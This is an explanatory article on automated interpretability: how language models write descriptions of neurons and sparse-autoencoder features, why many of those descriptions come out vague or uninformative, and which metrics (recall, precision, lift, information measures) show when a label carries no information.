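# Vague automatic descriptions of language model features: why they arise and how to tell a real pattern from none

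## How a feature gets its automatic description

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short English phrases describing what activates the internal parts of another. Researchers adopted it because a large model has far more internal parts than people could inspect one at a time. Public databases use the phrases as labels. The same process produces some labels exact enough that a reader knows what text to look for and others so general that they would fit almost any page of English.

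### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A surname such as Epperson may become "Epp" and "erson". For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers in one layer after another, and the last layer predicts the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the human brain, partly because both are hard to decode.

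The smallest unit that researchers try to label is the neuron. A layer's feed-forward network multiplies an incoming list of numbers h by a weight matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function act, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines neuron j as the j-th number after the nonlinear function, act(hW₁)ⱼ. The neuron counts as active on a token when that number is positive.

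Neurons are hard to label because a single neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to try to undo the mixing. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into numbers f₁, f₂, … fₙ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then approximates x as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where each d is a direction that stays fixed after training. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs of about 131,000 units for Google's model Gemma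 2 9B. On an average token, only 30 to 66 of those units are active, depending on the layer.

For the purposes of labelling, a feature is a unit, either a neuron or part of an SAE, that gives one number per token and is active on some tokens and zero or low on others. Its firing rate is the share of all tokens on which it is active. One feature on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that publishes data on the features of many models, is labelled "the name 'Max' in various contexts". Its firing rate is 0.010%, or one token in ten thousand. When active, it raises the model's scores for certain next tokens, including "imus", "imize" and "Payne", which would complete "Maximus", "maximize" and "Max Payne", the name of a video-game hero.

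### From corpus to phrase

Gemma 2 9B, a model of modest size, has 42 layers, so one SAE per layer with 131,000 units each gives about 5.5 million features. A person who spent a minute on each feature would need more than 40 years of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues produced human descriptions of 100 features to compare with the automatic ones.

Their automatic pipeline is typical of the field. It starts with a corpus, in their case a sample of 10 million tokens of web text. They run the model on this text 256 tokens at a time and record where and how strongly each feature is active. A feature that fires as often as the "Max" example would be active about a thousand times in such a sample. Many features are much rarer. In an average layer, 30% of the 131,000 features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data,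 those shares fell to 15% and 1%. The choice of corpus therefore limits the evidence a language model has when it describes a feature.

The next step is to select activating snippets, short stretches of text on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues take 40 per feature, each 32 tokens long, and accept that a feature whose pattern only shows over a longer passage will get a poor description. The description also depends a good deal on whether the 40 snippets are those with the strongest activations or a spread from weak to strong.

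To show which tokens in a snippet the feature was active on, the pipeline then puts double angle brackets around them and lists their activation strengths after the snippet. In one example from the prompt, the brackets enclose "over the moon" and the strengths are 5 for "over", 6 for "the" and 9 for "moon".

All this goes into a prompt for the explainer, the language model that writes the description. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They instruct the explainer to summarize concisely what the snippets have in common, without listing possible interpretations. It doesn't have to mention uninformative snippets. The prompt includes a few worked examples of the expected form. For "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The explainer replies in the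 same form, and the last line of its reply becomes the feature's description.

A second language model, the scorer, can then test the phrase. It is given the description but none of the snippets that the explainer saw. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token of a text. In detection, it predicts which of several snippets activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones that activate the feature. For detection and fuzzing, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues found a median accuracy of 0.51 on both tasks when they gave features random descriptions, compared with 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing when they used the real ones.

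Writing the phrases now costs about $200 per million features by their estimate. Checking them by fuzzing, with 100 snippets per feature on the same Llama model, costs about $6,800 per million, over thirty times as much. According to an older Neuronpedia help page, only some of the platform's descriptions have a score, which is not surprising at those prices.

### From OpenAI's neurons to Neuronpedia

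The process dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about a third of one percent, reached a simulation score of 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI suggested that the neurons might be part of the problem, since some may represent many concepts at once, or a concept for which people have no word. The descriptions were also overly broad, a problem noticed during this original work and first by Leo Gao, according to the paper's list of contributions.

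Later in 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, applied the method to SAE features instead of neurons. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained SAEs on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features scored higher than descriptions of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median fuzzing score was 0.81 for SAE features and 0.55 for neurons, the latter hardly better than the score for random descriptions. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where SAE features scored 0.76 and neurons 0.62.

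Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also multiplied the number of things to label. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this tooling, estimated that labelling 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 by earlier methods would cost about $200,000. In July 2024 it published a pipeline that would do the job for $1,300. The pipeline also changed the format of the explainer's input. Bills and colleagues had listed one token per line with a number beside it, while EleutherAI used running text with the active tokens in brackets. With their 2025 paper, Paulo and colleagues released Delphi, a library for the whole pipeline, and descriptions for several large sets of features, which anyone can look up on Neuronpedia.

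Neuronpedia began by collecting descriptions of neurons from volunteers before it turned to SAEs, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* recounts. It now hosts several labelling methods. One, *oai_token-act-pair*, is the method of Bills and colleagues with newer explainers. A revision from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also shows the explainer the tokens that the feature most promotes as the model's next word, and instructs it to omit padding such as "phrases related to...". It includes the promoted tokens because some features, known as output features, are easier to describe by what they make the model predict than by the text that activates them. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) announced a further method that June, which gives even more concise descriptions and is better at recognising output features.

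The newer labels are shorter, but it is less clear whether they are better guides. The page for Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, which imitates a method of Anthropic's, shows one Gemma feature with labels from two explainers. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labeled it "science/tech". Both labels fit the snippet shown, a line from a medical study whose population was "non-consecutively included". But someone with the first label would expect the feature to be active on text containing that string of letters, while someone with the second would expect it to be active on scientific prose.

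Sometimes the explainer model never produces a phrase. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method gives the explainer few instructions and relies on its intelligence. Recent entries cover Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs and similar tools for the Gemma 3 models. For one of those features, the stored description is several hundred words of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's working notes. The model tries one idea after another about what "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG" might have in common, and the text breaks off mid-sentence.

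Two works from 2026 depart from the standard process. *NeuronScope* (2026) still derives a phrase from strongly activating text, but treats it as a broad, raw explanation that begins a longer procedure. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* reports that Johnny Lin and David Chanin did without snippets. They took a model trained to put activations into words and fed it an SAE feature's decoder direction (the d in the sum above). The descriptions it produced were fairly coherent, though nobody yet knows quite why this works.

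### One feature with two descriptions

Paulo and colleagues report two descriptions of the same feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The explainer produced "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity" when given snippets sampled at random from everything that activates the feature. It produced "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved, often mentioning leftovers" when given only the strongest activations.

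Suppose a user has to say which of two new sentences activates the feature, "The leftover curry fed four of us on Sunday" or "The chairman of the committee spoke for an hour on Sunday". With the food description, the user can easily choose the first. The description about prepositions and articles fits both equally well, as it would nearly any English sentence, so the user would have to guess. Similarly, the scorer's accuracy was 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing with the food description, but 0.54 and 0.57 respectively with the other.

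The second description is a null description, meaning that a reader who uses it can predict where the feature is active little or no better than chance. It is hard to catch by eye partly because it isn't false. In this case the feature did have a pattern, because the same explainer found it in a different sample of snippets.

Such a label matters because people label millions of features so that they don't have to go back to the snippets. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the platform's users search for features by description. A search for "food" would miss this one if it had only the null description. Users also steer models with features, which means adding to or suppressing a feature's activation to change the output, and someone who wants a model to stop mentioning dinner has to know which feature to suppress.

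Labels also matter for reading circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at an answer. Anthropic released software that draws these chains as attribution graphs, which users can explore on Neuronpedia (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A graph can contain many features, and readers follow it largely by their labels. If a label is as vague as "tokens near prepositions", the reader can tell that some step happened there but has to open the snippets to find out which.

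## When a description tells the reader nothing

The fault in a null description such as "tokens near prepositions" is hard to see in the activating snippets, because they do contain prepositions. Readers can see it only by looking at other text that contains prepositions but doesn't activate the feature.

### From "pet" to "animal"

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron in an image model and six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet". The description "animal" also fits those three pictures, so checking them alone would not show that it is too broad. Checking the other three would, because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are also animals but don't activate the neuron.

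Two ratios keep these checks apart. Write A for the set of items on which the feature is active, D for the set of items that fit the description, and |A| for the number of items in A. Then:

recall = |A ∩ D| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ D| / |D|

Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the description covers. Precision is the share of the items fitting the description on which the feature is in fact active. "Animal" has a recall of 3/3 = 1 and a precision of 3/6 = 0.5. "Dog" is too narrow, so its recall is 0.67 and its precision 1. "Pet" gets 1 on both. A third ratio, intersection over union (IoU), drops when a description errs in either direction:

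IoU = |A ∩ D| / |A ∪ D|

It divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one of them, which gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Researchers often check labels by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the description applies. As Oikarinen and colleagues show, this procedure measures recall alone, and on recall "animal" and "pet" are tied. (They went on to test 18 scoring metrics for such blind spots, and most failed.)

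None of the three ratios compares a description with having no description at all. For that, one needs the firing rate, which is |A| divided by the total number of items N, and the lift:

lift = precision / firing rate

A lift of 1 means that the feature is active as often on items that fit the description as on items in general, so the description carries no information. "Animal" has a lift of 1 here because every picture shows an animal, so the neuron is active on both half of the pictures and half of the animals.

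Now suppose someone adds 594 pictures of cars and houses, none of which activate the neuron. The firing rate falls to 3/600 = 0.005. The precision of "animal" is still 0.5, but its lift is now 100, so the description is useful, though somewhat too broad. Whether a description is null depends on the material in which a user has to find the activations. A label like "medical terms" could help a user find them in general web text but be no help in a collection of medical abstracts.

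### One feature and three descriptions

The following numbers are invented. A feature is active on 100 of 10,000 sampled tokens, a firing rate of 0.01. Most of those 100 tokens are in recipe instructions, such as "stir", "simmer" and "the pan". The explainer describes the feature as "articles, conjunctions and nouns". That description fits 4,000 of the sampled tokens, and the feature is active on 60 of them. The table compares this description with two others of the same feature, and with a description of a second feature that is active on 500 tokens.

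| Description | Tokens that fit | Active among them | Recall | Precision | Lift | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "articles, conjunctions and nouns" | 4,000 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| "food and cooking" | 400 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 22.5 | 0.22 |
| "recipe instructions" | 120 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 67 | 0.57 |
| "plural nouns" (second feature) | 520 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 17 | 0.79 |

A recall of 0.60 for "articles, conjunctions and nouns" is less impressive than it looks, because the phrase fits 40% of all tokens. A random 40% of the sample would cover about 40 of the 100 activations. The lift is the ratio of the two shares, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. About one in 67 of the tokens that fit the phrase is active, compared with one in 100 of all tokens. For "recipe instructions", two in three of the fitting tokens are active.

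If the tokens were independent, the difference between 60 and 40 would be about four standard deviations, enough to be confident that the feature has some real connection with articles, conjunctions and nouns. But a real connection can still be too weak to be useful. With enough text, even a lift of 1.01 would be statistically significant.

A vague description of a rarely active feature is null if its lift is close to 1. There is no natural cut-off for "close", but a lift of 1.5 counts as null here because a feature with a firing rate of 0.01 can have a lift of up to 100.

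Comparing lifts between features is also risky, because the largest possible lift is 1 divided by the feature's firing rate. "Food and cooking" has a lift of 22.5 and "plural nouns" has a lift of 17, but "food and cooking" is the worse description, since more than three quarters of the tokens that fit it don't activate its feature. The "plural nouns" feature is active on 5% of tokens, so its lift cannot exceed 20. For a feature active on 90% of tokens, even a perfect description would have a lift of only 1.11.

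Information theory offers a measure that allows for this. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty, H, is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. For the recipe feature, p is 0.01 and H is 0.0808 bits per token. A description splits the tokens into those that fit it and those that don't, and the remaining uncertainty is the average of H over the two groups, weighted by their size. "Articles, conjunctions and nouns" lowers the uncertainty to 0.0796 bits, a reduction of 1.5%. "Food and cooking" removes 48% and "recipe instructions" 61%. For a different feature, the description "plural nouns" removes 74%.

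By this measure, a null description is much worse than one that is merely too broad. "Articles, conjunctions and nouns" gives a user no starting point for finding the feature. A user given "food and cooking" would search the right part of the corpus and, despite finding many false alarms there, could narrow the description by checking which food-related tokens don't activate the feature.

### Grammar is not the fault

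Many null descriptions are lists of parts of speech, but a label that mentions nouns or prepositions can still describe a real pattern. The label "plural nouns" in the last row of the table is purely grammatical, yet it has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.87.

Some features respond to grammar rather than topic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for the SAE features that a small language model, Pythia 70M, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how much each feature affected the model's prediction of verb forms like "is" and "are". Some of the features they found detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Words like "teachers", "parents" and "secretaries" can activate the same feature without sharing a topic, so a description that left out grammar would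 miss the only thing they have in common.

Marks and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers, to describe features from the text that activated them. They noticed that the volunteers often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as "plural nouns". A labelling pipeline that treated all grammatical labels as failures would also miss these patterns.

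The grading instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) are more careful. A language model grades explanations of SAE features from 1 to 5, giving 5 to a precise and nearly complete explanation, 4 to one that is slightly too broad, and 3 to one that is useful but moderately broad. Different words can count as the same pattern if they have the same function in context, but similar topics are not enough. "Plural nouns" could earn full marks under these rules. But the judge receives the explanation and a set of activating examples, so it cannot count the tokens that fit the label but don't activate the feature. It has to estimate breadth from the label's wording, which would be the same even if the feature were active on only one plural noun in fifty.

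### Correct descriptions that many features share

Even a description with high recall and high precision may not be enough to identify the feature it belongs to. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often features share a label in a public set that Marks and colleagues labeled by hand. The set covers 722 SAE features from two models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, but contains only 235 distinct labels. 593 features (82%) share their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

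To measure the overlap, McCann uses the mutual information between a feature F, picked at random from N features, and its label L:

I(F; L) = log₂ N − Σ (n / N) log₂ n

The sum runs over the distinct labels, and n is the number of features that carry each label. Identifying one feature among N takes log₂ N bits, and the sum is the average number of bits still needed after reading the label. If every feature had its own label, each n would be 1 and no more bits would be needed. If all features had the same label, the two terms would cancel and the label would give no information about which feature it came from.

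Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ N = 9.50 bits. The sum, which is the average shortfall, is 2.85 bits, so the labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. A shortfall of 2.85 bits is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The shortfall varies widely between labels. For example, "plural nouns" is on 101 features, or 14% of the total, so a reader given that label is still short by log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. That label alone accounts for about a third of the average shortfall.

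The question here is which feature a given label refers to, whereas the question about recipe instructions was where a given feature is active. A label can do well on one and badly on the other. Someone who searches a database for features that respond to plural nouns will be happy to find 101 of them. But someone who reads that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" to choose a verb doesn't learn which of the 101 it uses.

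McCann's percentages may not apply far beyond this set of labels, because of how its features were selected. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in the later conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced circuits in both models for four kinds of subject-verb agreement, using pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They had to label the features in a circuit to interpret it. Many features selected because they help a model choose between "has" and "have" will respond to plural nouns. Another of their circuits came from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, and many of the features in that circuit detect gendered pronouns or names.

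The 15 most common labels fit this explanation. Thirteen are about singular and plural nouns, subjects or verbs, and the other two are "she" and "he". The 15 labels together cover 326 of the 722 features. McCann found that labels resolve less in Gemma than in Pythia (62% of the maximum compared with 81%) and attributes this largely to the set including more Gemma features from the same conceptual region. A random sample of SAE features would probably contain fewer near-duplicates, but a full SAE with 131,000 features has far more features that could fit each short phrase, so the overlap in a complete set of labels could be smaller or larger than 82%.

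The paper also has two small inconsistencies that don't affect the main finding. It gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which makes 747, but its total is 722, and removing one duplicate entry doesn't account for the difference. McCann also describes the plural-noun features as spread over "18 layers", but according to the table's caption, these are 18 combinations of a layer and a component within it.

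It matters more that people wrote these labels. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test this. The opposite seems possible by the paper's own measure, which counts two labels as the same only if they are identical strings. The human labels average three words, while automatic explainers often write full sentences. Two features about leftovers might get "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved" and "References to meals and what remains of them". A reader could not use these sentences to tell the features apart, but the measure would count them as distinct labels.

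The same thing happens on a small scale in the hand-written set. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) appear as three separate labels, although most readers would take them to mean the same thing. The published figures therefore understate the overlap in this respect.

Identical wording is an even weaker basis for a penalty. One of McCann's proposed corrections divides a label's score by the number of features that carry it, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall to 0.009. A pipeline could escape the penalty by writing 101 paraphrases of "plural nouns" without telling the user anything more. The correction would also penalize correct labels. If a model has one feature for plural nouns in layer 3 and another in layer 5, the label is correct for both, but giving it to the second would halve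 the score of the first. McCann accepts that some of this repetition may reflect how the model works. The paper's other proposal, a discrimination score, would compare texts that activate a feature with texts that activate its closest neighbours, so paraphrasing a label would not by itself raise the score.

Storing the layer and component with each label, as databases already do, would separate many of the features that share a label, since 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in at least two layers. It would not be enough for "plural nouns", which describes 101 features in 18 places, an average of five or six in each.

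The annotators' notes suggest a better remedy for part of the problem. For some features labelled "plural nouns", the annotators added remarks such as "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" or "multiple languages". If a feature is active on plural nouns only in algebra, "plural nouns" is too broad and would have low precision on ordinary text. "Plural nouns in algebra" would be a better description and would reduce the overlap between labels. Only features that are active on plural nouns of every sort can correctly share the broader label. If two features are active on the same tokens, no description of the activating text can distinguish them, but they may still affect the output differently. A few of the notes record such effects, for instance that a feature predicts "are" or "were".

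The label "plural nouns" can be too broad for one feature and correct for another, and in both cases many other features may share it. It would be null only if the feature were active on plural nouns about as often as on anything else. Because the wording is the same in each case, telling them apart requires counting tokens.

### What could count against a description

Falsifiability, a standard from the philosophy of science, applies directly to vague labels. An explanation is falsifiable if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect the virtues of good explanations from several philosophical traditions and apply them to research on the insides of neural networks. They take falsifiability from Karl Popper and treat it as a condition that every valid explanation must meet.

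Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate SAEs well on falsifiability, but they assess whole methods, so their rating doesn't show that every label on an SAE feature is falsifiable. Whether observations can refute a label depends on how one reads it, and "articles, conjunctions and nouns" has at least two readings.

The description could mean that the feature is active only on tokens that fit it. Every activation on another token is then a counterexample and lowers recall. The invented sample contains 40 of these. The description could also mean that the feature is active on all tokens that fit it. In that case, every fitting token on which the feature is inactive is a counterexample and lowers precision, and the sample contains 3,940.

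A description can mean that a feature is active only on tokens that fit it, or on all tokens that fit it. Broadening the description makes the "only" claim safer, and the broadest description, "any token", makes it true of every feature. But it makes the "all" claim riskier, because each additional token that fits is one where the feature might be inactive. A person who checks a label against activating snippets is testing the "only" claim, which a vague label can easily pass. The easiest way to test a broad description is to look at text that fits it and see whether the feature is active there.

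Explainers often add hedges that, taken literally, make a description impossible for any single token to contradict. In "various tokens including articles, conjunctions and nouns", "including" allows for every other kind of token. In "tokens often precede or succeed prepositions", "often" allows for any exception. Automatic scoring deals with this by requiring the scorer to judge whether the feature is active on each text, however hedged the description is.

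A falsifiable description is also null if it is false. Labelling the recipe feature "words in Portuguese" would be as useless to a reader as labelling it "articles, conjunctions and nouns". But two or three activating snippets in English would be enough to discard the Portuguese label, whereas the vague one fits most of the snippets that anyone would think to check.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation precise if its predictions concentrate on a small part of what could happen. They note that this differs from the machine learning sense of precision defined above. Whether the predictions come true is a separate property, which they call accuracy. "Words in Portuguese" is precise in their sense but inaccurate. Their rubric gives the lowest mark for precision to methods that fail to penalise overly broad or vague predictions, which would include any method that checks labels by recall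 alone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that good explanations are hard to vary. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. This means that no small edit improves the fit by more than it increases the complexity.

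They apply the criterion to methods, but it can also be used as a rough check on a label. If "plural nouns" were changed to "singular nouns", a reader would look for almost entirely different tokens, and the description would fit much worse. But changing "articles, conjunctions and nouns" to "articles, prepositions and nouns" would make little difference to which tokens the reader looks for or how well the description fits. If a word can be swapped for another without making the fit worse, there was no evidence for choosing that word.

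## How the explainer arrives at a generic description

An explainer usually works only from text that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs only 40 activating snippets, so a property of English in general could look like a property of the feature.

### Five snippets with nothing to compare them to

Suppose a feature is active on the words in bold in these invented snippets:

1. The 8.15 never came, **and** we walked home from the station.
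2. The airline cancelled her flight and gave her **the** first seat on Monday.
3. They reached the gate too late for **boarding**.
4. Snow on the line had stopped **us** outside Leeds for two hours.
5. He missed the last ferry **because** his watch was slow.

The words in bold are two conjunctions, an article, a noun and a pronoun. An explainer that looks for what they have in common could answer "conjunctions, articles, pronouns and nouns", which is true of all five. "Events told in the past tense" is true of all five sentences. Now add three texts on which the feature is inactive:

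- The train reached York on time and we had lunch by the river.
- The doctor was ill, so she waited two hours at the clinic.
- He put the book back on the shelf and went to bed.

| Candidate description | Activating snippets that fit (of 5) | Inactive texts that fit (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "conjunctions, articles, pronouns and nouns" | 5 | 3 |
| "events told in the past tense" | 5 | 3 |
| "travel" | 5 | 1 |
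| "disrupted plans" | 5 | 1 |
| "disrupted journeys" | 5 | 0 |

The sentence about the book, which could come from any novel, is enough to count against the first two descriptions. Only the sentences about York and the clinic rule out "travel" and "disrupted plans". These two sentences are near-miss negatives, texts that closely resemble the activating snippets but don't activate the feature. A random sample would rarely contain them. Random contrast texts therefore mainly help rule out null descriptions, while near-miss negatives mainly help rule out descriptions that are merely too broad.

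The snippets do provide some contrast, because they include words on which the feature is inactive. In the first snippet, these include two articles and a pronoun, which a careful explainer could take as evidence against the grammatical description. But Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that the marked words are special and ask it for the patterns in the examples, without asking why the other words are unmarked.

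Marking also draws the explainer's attention to the wrong place when the pattern lies in the context. A language model's activations at each token carry information about the text before it, so a feature that tracks a subject can be active on any later word, even "the". *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a feature that is active only on the operator "<=" in a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The token alone would suggest a label about comparison signs, but the paper's explainer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the surrounding code and wrote "Binary search loop condition".

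A capable explainer would probably handle the five travel snippets too, since it already knows that articles are common. Real snippets are harder because they can begin and end mid-sentence and may include weak activations with little connection to the main pattern.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a label that can't be shown wrong using only text that activates the feature. A baseline method described one feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, while the paper's new method described it as responding to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so every title fits the broader label, but text written to match that label did not activate the feature. In another case, Neuronpedia's label was about web development instructions, and text written from it produced no activation. The new description named the programming language Dart and some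 of its components, and text written from that activated the feature strongly. Both cases were chosen to show the new method at its best, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

### One short answer, whatever the evidence

Paulo and colleagues' prompt requires a description and includes no option to say that the snippets have nothing in common. If the explainer finds no pattern, it can safely meet the requirement with a phrase that is true of almost any text.

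People find patterns in unrelated text even when they are free to say that there is none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets (14%) and only one did in another 11 (38%), so at least one person saw a pattern in more than half. Patterns in random sets covered about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven in sets that strongly activated a neuron. The annotators also differed a great deal, with one recording 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56. The experiment didn't test a language model as the explainer, but an explainer that has to name a pattern seems unlikely to be more cautious than people who didn't have to.

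The required format, a single short phrase, also encourages generic descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length. If a feature is active on two unrelated kinds of text, the phrase can name one of them, name both, or name a category broad enough to cover both. As that category gets broader, the description comes closer to conveying nothing about the feature.

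Allowing more words doesn't solve the problem, however. The full null description of Paulo and colleagues' food feature was 22 words long and was about prepositions and articles.

Spelling patterns are also hard for an explainer to detect, because a language model receives each token as a unit rather than as a row of letters and can only use what it has learned about how tokens are spelled. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the research programme SPAR, found a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". The automatic description was "short substrings", which may well be true of the tokens but leaves out the final "u". The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a larger one might have detected the pattern.

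### Strongest snippets or the whole range

In July 2024, Caden Juang and colleagues at EleutherAI tested how the choice of snippets affects descriptions. They used SAE features from GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3 70B as the explainer. In some runs they gave it only the 10, 20 or 40 snippets with the strongest activations. In others they gave it a random sample from the top 200, a random sample from all activating snippets, or a mixture of the two.

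Descriptions written from the top snippets were too narrow and missed much of the weaker activity. Descriptions written from snippets across the whole activation range scored better on detection and fuzzing. The test partly favoured them because its activating examples also came from every tenth of that range, and EleutherAI remarked that using similar snippets for writing and testing should raise the score.

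Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They added an embedding score, which measures how well a small text-comparison model can separate activating from inactive snippets by their similarity to the description. These are the median scores, with 0.5 as chance:

| Snippets shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
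| Random sample of all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Sampling snippets from the whole range raised the fuzzing and detection scores by 0.02 to 0.04 and lowered the embedding score by a similar amount. Scores for the middle half of the features spanned about 0.2 on each measure, so the choice of snippets mattered much less than which feature was being described.

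The median difference is small, but individual features can differ a lot, in either direction. For one feature, the explainer described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, when it was given the top snippets. When it was given snippets from the whole range, its description also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Neither description mentions that nearly all of these words contain the letters "buff". The opposite happened with the food feature, where the pattern was visible in the top snippets but not in the random sample.

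Top snippets lead to narrow descriptions because they tend to be alike. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature whose strongest activations are all on the word "compile", with weaker ones on some synonyms. An explainer given only the strongest activations would have no basis for mentioning the synonyms. Parkhamchuk and Payne count more than 98% of all activations in the lower part of the activation range.

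The same similarity between snippets can make a description too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but carries the description "belt". If every snippet contains "belt", the word is the obvious thing to name, and none of them shows that the feature ignores leather belts and seat belts. The strongest snippets leave out the weak activations, which show how far a pattern extends, and the inactive texts, which show where it stops.

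Top snippets can also have too little in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to ten separate concepts. The ten sentences that activate it most strongly might include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern. An explainer that still had to answer could only describe what any ten English sentences share.

Sampling the whole range has its own drawback. Most of a random sample consists of weaker activations, which are noisier. If only a few of the 40 snippets show the pattern clearly, a description written to cover all of them becomes general.

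### More reasoning and more information

EleutherAI also tried chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The explainer had to list a few interesting tokens and look for patterns in them, describe what the snippets shared, list the next tokens that the feature promotes, and then write a description. In other runs, the researchers added activation strengths or promoted tokens to the prompt.

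None of this raised the scores significantly. The model tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions, which the researchers thought might be due to its size or to running it in compressed form. The order of the steps may also have contributed. An explainer that starts by listing marked words such as "and", "the" and "us" can assign them a grammatical category before it has processed the context.

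Chain of thought made less difference in the 2025 results. With it, Paulo and colleagues' median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73, fuzzing stayed at 0.76, and the embedding score fell from 0.68 to 0.65. They left chain of thought out of their main experiments because it took more time and computing power for no clear gain. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the fuzzing and detection scores by 0.01 each. Showing 40 snippets instead of 10 raised median detection from 0.71 to 0.74, but with 60 it was 0.73. Both teams used Llama models from 2024, and the results may not hold for newer explainers trained to reason at length.

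### Another corpus, another pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied what individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model, respond to. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the model and read the ten that most strongly activated each neuron. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

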